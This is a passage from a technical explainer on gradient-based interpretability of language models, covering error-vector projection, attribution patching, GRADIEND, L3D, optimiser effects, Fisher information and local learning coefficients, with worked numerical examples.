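An MLP's input matrix reads from the residual stream, so Katz and colleagues project its inputs $x_t$ onto the vocabulary. The output matrix writes to the residual stream, so they project its error vectors $\delta_t$ instead. For each matrix, the other vector in the $(x_t, \delta_t)$ pair has one entry per neuron, so it can't be projected this way.

We can see why error vectors should be readable by following the loss back from the output. If the model gives the tokens probabilities $p$ and the target is token $t$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is $p - e_t$, where $e_t$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Ignoring the final normalisation, the error vector in the residual stream is then

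$$W_U^{\top}(p - e_t) = \sum_k p_k\, u_k - u_t,$$

where $u_k$ is token $k$'s row of the unembedding matrix. In words, it is the average of the rows the model currently favours, minus the row of the target.

In the toy model from earlier, *tea* has the row $(2, 1, 0)$ and *coffee* has $(2, -1, 0)$. Suppose the model gives *tea* a probability of 0.7 and *coffee* 0.3, and the target is *coffee*. The error vector is $0.7\,(2, 1, 0) - 0.7\,(2, -1, 0) = (0, 1.4, 0)$. Its token scores are 1.4 for *tea*, $-1.4$ for *coffee* and 0 for the weekdays. The target has the lowest score because training subtracts the gradient. The first coordinate of the error vector, which represents drinks in general, is 0 because the model already gives all its probability to drinks.

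The table shows an example from layer 14 of GPT-2 medium. The model completes the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" with *Barcelona*, and the target is *Paris*.

| Token | Top of the input's list | Bottom of the error vector's list | Length of the error vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | punctuation, *the* | *Paris*, *Paris*, *ienne* | 0.029 |
| ion | *fall*, *fish*, *wood* | *France*, *ée*, *É* | 0.035 |
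| el | *Cruz*, *McC*, *Esp* | *Libyan*, *Libya*, *France* | 0.067 |
| Messi | *Jr*, *Junior*, *Sr* | *vu*, *igmat*, *tain* | 0.165 |
| plays | *football*, *golf*, *alongside* | *Paris*, *hotels*, *Merit* | 0.026 |
| for | *Team*, *team*, *a* | *Paris*, *Paris*, *Copenhagen* | 0.165 |

The last row is the clearest. Training would make this layer promote *Paris* when the stream suggests a team. The error vector at "Messi" is just as long, but its list is unreadable. In GPT2-xl, the longest error vectors were at the subject of the sentence in the first layers and at the last token in roughly the second quarter of the layers. Most other tokens contributed almost nothing.

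Katz and colleagues describe what a training step does to the MLP as "imprint and shift". For a neuron without a gate, one token changes the two weight vectors by

$$\Delta w_{\text{in}} = -\eta\, \varepsilon\, x, \qquad \Delta w_{\text{out}} = -\eta\, a\, \delta,$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation and $\varepsilon$ is the error at its input sum. The first change is the imprint. It adds or subtracts a copy of the input, so the neuron will respond more or less strongly to similar inputs. The second change is the shift, which moves the output vector towards the target token.

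The direction of the shift depends on the sign of the activation. Take two neurons with activations of 2 and $-1$, an error vector of $(0.5, -1)$ and a step size of 0.1. Their output vectors move in opposite directions, by $(-0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.05, -0.1)$. Multiplying by the activations gives the changes in their contributions, $(-0.2, 0.4)$ and $(-0.05, 0.1)$, so both neurons push the output in the same direction. Someone who reads the gradients of single neurons could easily conclude, wrongly, that training was strengthening *Paris* in one neuron and weakening it in the other.

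Katz and colleagues tested the account by editing facts without calculating any gradient. They ran the model once on a prompt, took the last token's activations in one MLP, and added the outer product of the target's unembedding vector and those activations to the MLP's output matrix. On 1,000 facts in GPT2-xl, this was about as good as the leading editing methods at making the model give the new answer to the same prompt. It was worse than ROME, one of those methods, at applying the new fact to paraphrases of the prompt and at leaving other facts unchanged. The result supports the shift half of the account only weakly, because adding a token's unembedding vector to the stream would raise that token's score whether or not training works this way. Katz and colleagues also warn that their results may confuse editing a fact with shifting the output.

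### What training would change and what the component does now

The formula $\delta x^{\top}$ contains the input and the error but not $W$. The current weights affect the gradient only indirectly, through the output they pass to the rest of the model. A matrix's gradient can therefore strongly reflect a concept that is unrelated to the matrix's current weights.

For example, when the prompt was "Obama grew up in" and the target was *Paris*, the error vectors in most layers of GPT-2 small gave *Paris* or related words such as *Macron*. The residual stream carries the error from the output back to every layer, so the target appears in nearly every layer, whether or not that layer stores anything about Paris. A simple control is to repeat the calculation with *Rome* as the target. Differences between the two results come from the choice of target, while what stays the same is more likely to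 reflect the prompt and the component.

Katz and Wolf (2024), in *Reversed Attention*, extended the approach to attention heads. Let $e_{ij} = \delta_i^{\top} W_{OV}\, \hat{x}_j$, which measures how much the loss would rise if position $i$ took more from position $j$. The gradient for the match between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ is

$$R_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big(e_{ij} - \sum_k A_{ik}\, e_{ik}\Big).$$

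Like an attention pattern, $R$ has one number for every pair of positions. Where that number is negative, training would increase the attention. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token, with $e = 0$, and 0.1 to *tomato*, with $e = -2$. The weighted average of $e$ is $-0.2$, so before the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ the values in $R$ are 0.18 for the first token and $-0.18$ for *tomato*, and training would move attention to *tomato*. If *tomato* had received only 0.001 of the attention, its value would be about $-0.002$. A head that puts almost no attention on a token therefore gets almost no gradient towards it, even if attending to it would help.

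Katz and Wolf gave GPT-2 small the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of", with *tomato* as the target. One head in layer 11 attended mostly to the first token, but its gradient was concentrated on the link from "of" to "tomato". They point out that the gradient shows how training would repurpose the head, not necessarily the head's current function.

The size of a head's gradient does give some information about its present role, however. Katz and Wolf switched off all the heads in GPT2-xl, switched them back on in order of gradient size, and averaged the accuracy as they did so. For naming capital cities after five examples, the average was 0.42. It was 0.40 for an order based on intervening on each head separately, 0.19 for a random order and 0.07 for one based on ordinary attention. With one example, when the model did poorly, gradients were often worse than interventions, scoring 0.07 against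 0.15 on antonyms. Katz and Wolf also added the average of $R$ over several training examples, suitably scaled, to the attention patterns of GPT2-xl. This raised the model's accuracy at capitalising words, with no examples in the prompt, from 0% to 94%.

Even the change that training would make isn't always meaningful. The forum post *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings* kept the language model ModernBERT fixed and trained only the embeddings of the words in "The animal that says bark is a", so that the model would predict what it normally predicts for "neigh". The loss fell almost to zero, but the embedding of *bark* moved only 0.8 units, although *neigh* was 2.5 units away. The movement had a cosine similarity of just 0.3 with the direction of *neigh*, and the post calls this an unusually good example. Training can adjust thousands of numbers, so many small changes can correct the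 output, and few of them correspond to a word.

### Learning a feature direction from many gradients

A gradient from one sentence mixes the feature of interest with everything else about that sentence. Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, address this by comparing gradients for two possible answers. In "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", the correct word is *she* and the alternative is *he*. At the logits, the two gradients are $p - e_{\text{she}}$ and $p - e_{\text{he}}$, so their difference is

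$$(p - e_{\text{she}}) - (p - e_{\text{he}}) = e_{\text{he}} - e_{\text{she}}.$$

The model's own prediction has cancelled out. Every step back through the network is linear in the error, so the difference between the two parameter gradients is the gradient of the score of *he* minus the score of *she*.

GRADIEND then trains a small encoder and decoder on many such examples. The encoder compresses a gradient $g$ into one number, and the decoder expands that number into a change to the weights:

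$$h = \tanh(w_e \cdot g + b_e), \qquad \text{dec}(h) = h\, w_d + b_d.$$

The input is the gradient for the correct word, and the decoder has to reproduce the difference between the two gradients. Studying $n$ weights this way requires $3n + 1$ learned parameters. One can apply the method to a single matrix, but Drechsel and Herbold used all of a model's weights except those in the final prediction layers.

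If the encoder outputs exactly 1 for one class and $-1$ for the other, equally often, the best $w_d$ is the average of the gradient differences after reversing the sign for one class. Calculating this average requires no training, so it is a useful baseline. The encoder also makes it possible to test the feature on new gradients. In seven models, from DistilBERT to Llama-3.2-3B, the average correlation between $h$ and the correct gender was 0.98. It fell to 0.88 when the test included neutral words, for which $h$ should be near 0. Race and religion were harder for the Llama models, probably because their tokenizer splits many of the target words into several tokens.

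Adding a multiple of $\text{dec}(h)$ to the weights can also change the model's behaviour. Drechsel and Herbold scored each way of reducing gender bias by its average rank on two tests, where 1 is the best possible score. GRADIEND scored 0.46, higher than any other method that changes the weights, and the unedited models scored 0.17. Combining it with a method that removes gender information from the model's activations raised the score to 0.88. For race and religion, the edits did much less, and some harmed the model's general language ability. The training sentences for these were also less carefully chosen. For example, nothing separated the religious sense of *Christian* from the first name.

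The German word for "the" provides a harder test of what a gradient direction means. It has six singular forms, which depend on gender and grammatical case, and the same form can serve more than one combination. For example, *der* is masculine in the nominative but feminine in the dative and genitive. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) trained a separate GRADIEND for each change, such as *der* to *die* in the nominative, and compared the 1,000 weights that each affected most. For changes between the same two words, the largest overlap averaged 75–90%, depending on the words. In a control group with different words, it averaged 39%. In most models, a direction trained on one case also shifted the probabilities in others. They conclude that the models don't rely purely on grammatical rules and have partly memorised which article goes with which context.

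The outer-product formula suggests a simpler explanation for part of this. Every change from *der* to *die* starts from the same error at the logits, $e_{\text{die}} - e_{\text{der}}$ or its negative, whatever the grammatical case. Gradients in the later layers would therefore overlap even in a model that followed the rules perfectly. The control group used different words, so it doesn't rule this out. Drechsel and colleagues also trained on examples from the other cases, with a target change of zero, but those examples mainly teach the encoder to output zero. The training loss doesn't measure whether the decoded change affects the other cases.

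Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *The GRADIEND Python Package*, compared 45 such directions in a multilingual model. The directions suggested, for example, that the model associates *Muslim* with negative sentiment. Drechsel and Herbold treat these patterns as hypotheses because the comparison has no null controls. One control would be to train the same number of directions on arbitrary word pairs.

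### Finding directions without choosing a feature

GRADIEND requires a feature to look for. Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) instead searches for a set of directions such that any example's gradient can be rebuilt from a few of them. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) introduced L3D in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* as an alternative to attribution-based parameter decomposition. The directions don't have to add up to the model's weights, because L3D decomposes only gradients.

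The method first needs a loss. For each example, L3D takes the model's output on another, randomly chosen example as a reference, and calculates the gradient of the difference between the two outputs. Chrisman and colleagues also considered a uniform reference and the average output, but thought these would bias the result towards unusual outputs or average away important patterns. L3D then learns two matrices that rebuild each gradient $g$ as

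$$\hat{g} = V_{\text{out}}\, \operatorname{TopK}(V_{\text{in}}\, g).$$

$V_{\text{in}}$ gives every direction a score, and TopK keeps the largest 10% of scores across a batch of examples. The columns of $V_{\text{out}}$ are the directions. Each direction has low rank within each weight matrix.

| Model | Directions | Error in the rebuilt gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Five concepts stored in two dimensions | 5 | 19% |
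| Ten inputs mixed through a smaller hidden layer | 10 | 6.4% |
| Squares of five inputs | 5 | 32% |
| One attention block of a small story-writing model | 100 | 40% |
| One block of an image classifier | 100 | 23% |

In the three toy models, each direction matched one input. In the second model, the directions also recovered the numbers the model used to mix its inputs, with an $r^2$ of 0.92. Moving the weights along one direction mostly changed the outputs for the matching input, although large moves in the third model also changed the outputs for other inputs. The sign of a direction is arbitrary, so one has to try both.

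The evidence from the two real models is more limited. In the story-writing model, one direction mattered most after "Once upon" and mainly affected the score of *a*. Another linked "Thank" to *you*, and a third affected the scores of names after phrases like "Lily and". Chrisman and colleagues found most of the 100 directions interpretable, but the 40% error leaves much of the gradient unexplained. The image classifier had a lower error, but its directions were harder to interpret and about 40% of them were never used.

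Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, applied a similar idea to 5,000 training examples for Gemma-3 4B. Raw gradients are dominated by directions in which small weight changes have large effects, so Rosser first rescaled them to correct for this. The method then learned 500 directions, called atoms. An atom's coherence is the average cosine similarity among the gradients of its main examples, and only 43 atoms had a coherence above 0.1. The best atoms corresponded to kinds of task, such as short factual questions, grammar correction and arithmetic, rather than topics.

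Rosser tested five atoms by adding them to the weights. Adding one raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0%. Its coherence was 0.103. An atom for yes-or-no answers had a coherence of 0.647 but could only raise the share of such answers from 39% to 51%. Coherence, which measures how similar the gradients of an atom's examples are, is therefore a poor guide to how much the atom can change the model. The tests measured only surface patterns, such as lines that begin with a bullet.

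### The target, the average and confident predictions

The gradients of a loss, of a single logit and of the difference between two logits are easy to mix up.

| What one differentiates | Gradient at the logits | When the model is already certain of $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| The loss for target $t$ | $p - e_t$ | Nearly zero |
| The logit of $t$ | $e_t$ | Unchanged |
| The logit of $t$ minus the logit of $s$ | $e_t - e_s$ | Unchanged |

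Training moves against the gradient of a loss, so the favoured token is at the bottom of the list, whereas for the gradient of a logit that one wants to raise, it is at the top. If a gradient reading seems opposite to what the model would learn from the text, the most likely reason is a sign error. One can check the sign by taking a very small step on a copy of the model, which should lower the loss if the sign is right.

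The first row of the table also shows why text that the model predicts well gives almost no gradient. The target's entry in $p - e_t$ is $-0.001$ when its probability is 0.999 and $-0.99$ when its probability is 0.01, so one surprising token can contribute as much to the gradient as 990 well-predicted ones. The average gradient over ordinary text may therefore mostly reflect typos and rare names. In the German study, the models gave the correct article such a high probability that training on those gradients was unstable. Drechsel and colleagues solved this by using the gradient for the wrong article as the encoder's input.

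Tiny gradients can still produce token lists. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a constant vector, so in Backward Lens even a vector of zeros produces a list, with commas and *the* at the top and *VIDIA* and *advertisement* at the bottom. Katz and colleagues found the same tokens for gradients close to zero. If the same odd tokens keep appearing in unrelated places, the vectors may be close to zero, so it is worth checking their length before interpreting them.

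Averaging can also hide large gradients. Suppose the toy model gives *tea* and *coffee* a probability of 0.5 each, and each is correct half the time. The error vector is $(0, -1, 0)$ when *tea* is correct and $(0, 1, 0)$ when *coffee* is, so the average is zero, although the model uses this direction to tell the two drinks apart. More generally, training drives the average gradient on the training data towards zero. One can check for this cancellation by dividing the length of the average gradient by the average length of the individual gradients. For 100 unrelated gradients of equal length, the ratio would be about 0.1. If the ratio is near or below that, the examples have little in common, and it is better to group them or read them separately.

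Large batches also remove the benefit of low rank. One hundred texts of 512 tokens give 51,200 outer products, far more than the 1,024 dimensions of GPT-2 medium's residual stream. The gradient can then have full rank, so choosing directions requires SVD or a similar method. Comparing gradient lengths between components requires balanced weights, as described earlier.

### From the gradient to the actual update

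The examples so far use plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with other optimisers, which transform the gradient before changing the weights. Backward Lens leaves out this transformation, and Katz and colleagues note that an optimiser such as Adam changes the rank of the update.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: $m$ for the gradient and $v$ for its square. It changes the weight by

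$$\Delta W_{ij} = -\eta\, \frac{m_{ij}}{\sqrt{v_{ij}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On the very first step, after Adam's standard correction for averages that start at zero, this is just $-\eta$ times the sign of the gradient. Small and large entries then change by the same amount.

Muon treats a matrix as a whole. It takes a running average of the gradient, whose SVD is $U \Sigma V^{\top}$, and replaces every singular value with approximately 1:

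$$\Delta W = -\eta\, U V^{\top}.$$

To compare them, add a second token to the first example, with $x = (2, -1)$ and a much smaller error vector of $(0.02, 0.01)$. The gradient has singular values of 2.5 and 0.05, one for each token. With a step size of 0.1 and no earlier steps, the outputs move as follows:

| Optimiser | Change on $(1, 2)$ | Change on $(2, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | $(-0.25, 0.5)$ | $(-0.01, -0.005)$ |
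| Adam | $(-0.3, 0.3)$ | $(-0.1, 0.1)$ |
| Muon | $(-0.1, 0.2)$ | $(-0.2, -0.1)$ |

Plain gradient descent hardly changes the output for the second token. Adam changes it much more, but almost entirely as a side effect of the first token, because the signs of the gradient, and so Adam's update, would be the same without the second token. Muon moves both outputs equally far, each in the direction that reduces its own error, so a small error leads to as large a change as a big one.

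Adam can also raise the rank. The matrix with rows $(2, 1, 1)$, $(1, -1, 2)$ and $(1, 2, -1)$ has rank 2, because the third row is the first minus the second, but the matrix of its signs has rank 3. The update then no longer splits into one pair of vectors per token. Muon makes all the singular values of its update nearly equal, so the update's SVD directions are unreliable. It is better to decompose the running average before Muon equalises its singular values.

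The running averages also include gradients from earlier batches, so an update may contain tokens that appear nowhere in the current text. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly regardless of the text. Developers rarely publish the optimiser's running averages with a model, so outsiders can calculate a gradient but usually not the update that the original training run would have made next.

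One can choose an optimiser, take one step on a copy of the model, and subtract the old weights from the new ones. Projecting both this difference and the raw gradient onto the vocabulary and comparing the results shows whether the reading depends on the optimiser. The same projection works for the sum of many updates, and *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) applies it to the total weight change from fine-tuning.

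## Scoring components by gradient and curvature

Gradients can also estimate how much each component matters to the model's current output. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and measuring the effect of removing each one would take a separate run of the model for each neuron. A gradient-based score estimates all of these effects from a single backward pass, which computes every gradient by working back from the output.

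### Gradient times activation

Let $M$ be the output of interest, such as the logit of *are* minus the logit of *is*, and let $a$ be a component's activation. Extending the slope at $a$ in a straight line gives the first-order approximation

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

Removing the component means setting $a' = 0$, which lowers the output by about

$$\text{score} = a\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

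For an attention head, both factors are vectors and the score is their dot product. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5, and another has an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 3. Their scores are 2 and 1.5, so the first matters more despite its smaller gradient. The product also avoids the rescaling problem described earlier, because rescaling a ReLU neuron multiplies its activation and divides its gradient by the same factor.

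The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly between $a$ and $a'$. A component's direct contribution to a logit is linear if the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed. Effects through later layers usually aren't linear, because they pass through softmax, gates and more normalisation.

An activation of zero may never occur in practice, so researchers often replace the activation with its value on a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with a singular subject. Activation patching makes this replacement in an actual run, while attribution patching estimates its effect from the gradient. According to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components there are. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and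 position to patch. *AtP* recommends using activation patching only on the components with the highest estimates. This removes false positives, but it can't recover an important component whose estimate is close to zero.

### When the slope is flat

The standard example of such a miss is

$$f(x) = 1 - \operatorname{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

at $x = 2$. The ReLU receives $-1$ and outputs 0, so $f(2) = 1$ and the gradient is 0. The score is therefore 0 as well. But $f(0) = 0$, so setting $x$ to 0 changes the output by 1. The function has levelled off, or saturated, and its slope at $x = 2$ contains no information about the drop further down.

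Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the slope along the whole path from 0 to the actual activation:

$$\text{score} = a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 below $x = 1$ and 0 above it, so the average is $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct answer of 1. In practice, one samples the slope at a few points, and each point needs its own backward pass. With five points, at $x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6$ and $2$, the estimate is 0.8.

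Another option is to change the rules of the backward pass. DeepLIFT, an older method, runs the model on the actual input and a reference input. It then replaces each nonlinear function's slope with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. Here the ReLU's input goes from 1 to $-1$ and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the score is again 1.

Relevance patching, described in *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), treats the attention pattern, the scale of each normalisation step and the gating part of functions such as Swish as constants during the backward pass. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals. Without the halving, a SwiGLU neuron with a gate sum of 3, an input sum of 2 and an activation of 5.7 would pass back a total of 11.4, because both sums would get full credit for the product.

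RelP does not repair the ReLU example, since the constant for an inactive ReLU is 0. If Swish replaces the ReLU, RelP repairs about half of the error:

| | With ReLU | With Swish | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1 | 1 | |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | 0.8 | 0.83 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RelP | 0 | 0.54 | 1 |

In real models, the improvement can be much larger. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on the task of supplying the right name, as in the earlier "Jerry and Mary" sentence. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. But because RelP treats the attention pattern as constant, it gives a score of zero to any component that matters only by changing a later head's attention pattern.

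### How large the errors are

Attribution patching leaves out the curvature of the output. If $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ is the table of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation, the largest missing term is usually $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate it with one more backward pass. For large changes, they split the path into several steps and correct each one. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

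| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |

Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama, because Zhang and Wang followed a separate path for each head. Errors on factual prompts remain large with every method. On Pythia, the single-step correction overshoots and makes the estimate worse. This correction would also fail on the ReLU example, where both the slope and the curvature are zero at $x = 2$.

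Most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the total curvature, and using it for the correction gave errors above 750%. The ratio of the missing curvature term to the original estimate is a more useful warning sign, with a suggested threshold of 0.3. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens had a ratio of 1.32. It ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

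Errors can also arise when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 10 to the output directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is only 0.1. To reduce such errors, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. They also recalculate the attention softmax exactly for queries and keys, which prevents many misses in saturated heads and takes less compute than two forward passes.

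A few components often account for most of the error in attribution patching, and each component's estimate tends to be off by a similar amount on different prompts of the same task. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) therefore proposes actually patching a few well-chosen components and using the errors in their estimates to correct the other estimates.

### Components that back each other up

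Suppose two components both have an activation of 1 and the output is

$$M = 1 - \operatorname{ReLU}(1 - a - b).$$

The output is 1. Removing either component leaves it at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Both gradients are 0, which correctly predicts the effect of removing one component but would lead someone to discard the pair. Integrated gradients has the same problem if it varies one activation at a time. If it moves both from 0 to 1 together, each component gets a score of $\tfrac{1}{2}$. Real models contain this kind of backup, as in the group of six neurons for "an" described earlier, where removing any one neuron did almost nothing.

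Softmax can produce this effect inside a single attention head. Suppose a head's attention scores for three tokens are 5, 5 and 0, and the tokens' values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.997. Masking the first token moves most of its attention to the second, so the output falls only to 0.993. The gradient with respect to the first score is 0.002, although masking the first two tokens together would reduce the output to 0.

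*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and introduces a method, GIM, that adjusts the softmax gradient to counter it. GIM did very well at finding sets of components that reproduce a behaviour. But Zhang and Wang found that on 12 of 13 tasks it was worse than plain attribution patching at predicting the effect of patching a single component. These results are compatible because a backup component has little effect alone but may still belong in the set. The choice of method therefore depends on whether a score should measure a component's individual effect or whether it belongs in such a set.

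### A small set of neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues used gradient-based scores to find which neurons control whether Llama-3.1-8B uses a singular or plural verb. Their prompts come from four sentence templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with *have* rather than *has*. For each template, they scored every neuron at every token position on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested the highest-scoring ones on 40 new pairs.

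The test leaves the selected neurons unchanged and sets the others to their average activations. Suppose the correct verb's logit is normally 4 higher than the wrong one's, and the two logits are equal when every neuron is at its average. If the selected neurons alone give a difference of 3.8, their faithfulness is $3.8 / 4 = 0.95$. Setting only the selected neurons to their averages should bring the difference close to 0.

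About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. These totals count a neuron separately at each token position. The attention heads kept running normally, so the result doesn't show that 200 neurons could do the whole task.

The comparison with sparse autoencoders depended on the units used to represent the MLP and the method used to score them. Earlier studies represented the MLP by the coordinates of its output vector, which are coordinates of the residual stream and have no special meaning. Using neuron activations instead made the sets about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, the sets of neurons were still somewhat larger than the sets of autoencoder features. Switching to RelP closed this gap and reduced the number of backward passes from ten to one. The autoencoders had an advantage in this comparison because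 their sets could include an error term, which carries whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Results for Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters were similar.

RelP's advantage may be specific to small components. On a benchmark that scores connections between whole heads and MLPs in Llama-3.1, RelP and ordinary gradients both had an average error of 0.08, while two versions of integrated gradients had 0.10 and 0.16.

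Arora and colleagues also traced questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of the model. For this question, 257 neurons scored above their threshold. The researchers picked 23 with relevant descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. In most of their 50 questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model name the state instead of its capital. Because the researchers chose the neurons by hand, this is more a demonstration than a measure of how readable such sets are. They also consider a reasonably complete set too large for a person to interpret easily.

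### Checking scores against random weights

A score should depend on what the model has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing this on gradient maps, which highlight the pixels that influence an image classifier. They replaced the model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and found that some maps barely changed. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the best-known failures were guided backpropagation and deconvolution. Both change the rules of the backward pass, so newer methods that do the same need this check too. Adebayo and colleagues also suggested training a model on shuffled labels, which should change the maps as well, but a method can pass both checks and still be useless.

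Results for current methods are mixed and depend on the measure of similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of an image model. The integrated gradients maps changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.63 between the old and new maps. Maps from two other methods had similarities close to 1. A fourth type of map, built into the model, had a similarity of 0.96, but the tenth of the image with the highest importance scores overlapped with the corresponding tenth in the original map by only 11%, about what chance would give.

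Cosine similarity is misleading here because the maps contain only positive numbers. The vectors $(1, 1.1, 0.9)$ and $(1.1, 0.9, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but the rank correlation of their entries is $-0.5$. By rank correlation, the maps in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) changed a lot when the authors randomised the model. However, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found that some of its maps became more stable when they depended on deeper layers, even though the authors had randomised the last three feed-forward layers. *Playing the network backward* (2026) warns that the part of any map that comes from the image can keep similarity high after randomisation.

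The same check works for heads and neurons. One randomises the weights in a copy of the model, recalculates the scores and compares the two rankings. Randomising only the later layers is a weaker test, because it doesn't change the activations of earlier components, and the activation is one of the two factors multiplied to give each score.

### Fisher information

The scores so far concern activations on particular prompts. For scoring a component's weights, curvature is more informative than the parameter gradient because it shows how quickly the model's behaviour changes as the weights move away from their trained values. As noted earlier, training drives the gradient's average towards zero.

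Fisher information measures this through the model's predictions. For a single weight $w$ it is

$$F_w = \operatorname*{average}_{\text{text},\; k \sim p}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial w}\right)^2\right],$$

where $k$ is a token drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities $p$. To estimate it, one draws a token, calculates the gradient, squares it, and averages over many positions. Many implementations use the token that actually came next, which is more convenient but gives a different quantity.

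Removing the weight changes the predictions by a KL divergence of roughly $\tfrac{1}{2} w^2 F_w$, the same approximation that gave the effectiveness of virtual weights. Adding this up over a component's weights gives a quick score, but the sum ignores how the weights work together. It also inherits the problem of saturation. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and a single weight is the difference between their logits:

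| Weight | Probability of the favoured token | $F_w$ | Estimated divergence | Actual divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.68 |

The larger weight matters more, but the model is so confident that a small change to the weight hardly affects its prediction.

### The local learning coefficient of one component

The local learning coefficient measures how precisely the weights have to be set, instead of how steeply the loss rises. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, restrict it to one component by holding all the other weights fixed. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings of the component's weights that change the loss by less than $t$. The coefficient is

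$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)},$$

so halving the permitted change in the loss shrinks the volume by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$. For a single weight at a distance $x$ from its trained value:

| Rise in loss | Second derivative at $x = 0$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 2 | 0.5 |
| $100x^2$ | 200 | 0.5 |
| $x^4$ | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Steepness does not affect $\lambda$, while ten independent weights of the first type would have a $\lambda$ of 5. So $\lambda$ is closer to a count of the weights that matter than to a measure of how much they matter.

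Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a real model. Wang and colleagues instead sample the component's weights near their trained values, using gradient steps with added noise and a pull back towards those values. Their estimate is the average rise in loss multiplied by a constant, $n\beta$, that depends on the sample size and the amount of noise. If $n\beta$ is 100 and the loss rises by 0.2 on average, the estimate is 20. The theory assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is hard to verify and often false during training, so Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the estimates more than their values.

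They applied the method to a two-layer transformer without MLPs, at many points during training. Heads with the same function had similarly shaped curves, and automatically clustering the curves gave groups that matched the head types they had identified from behaviour. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, while heads with high coefficients had memorised many common sequences of three or four tokens. A head with a low coefficient can therefore be important but simple.

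Measuring coefficients on different kinds of text can distinguish heads that otherwise look similar. Two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. As expected, removing that head did the most damage to the model's predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. These results come from a very small model, and the authors say they could not have confidently grouped the heads from their final coefficients alone. That limits the method's use on released models without saved training checkpoints.

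### Tracing bad outputs to training examples

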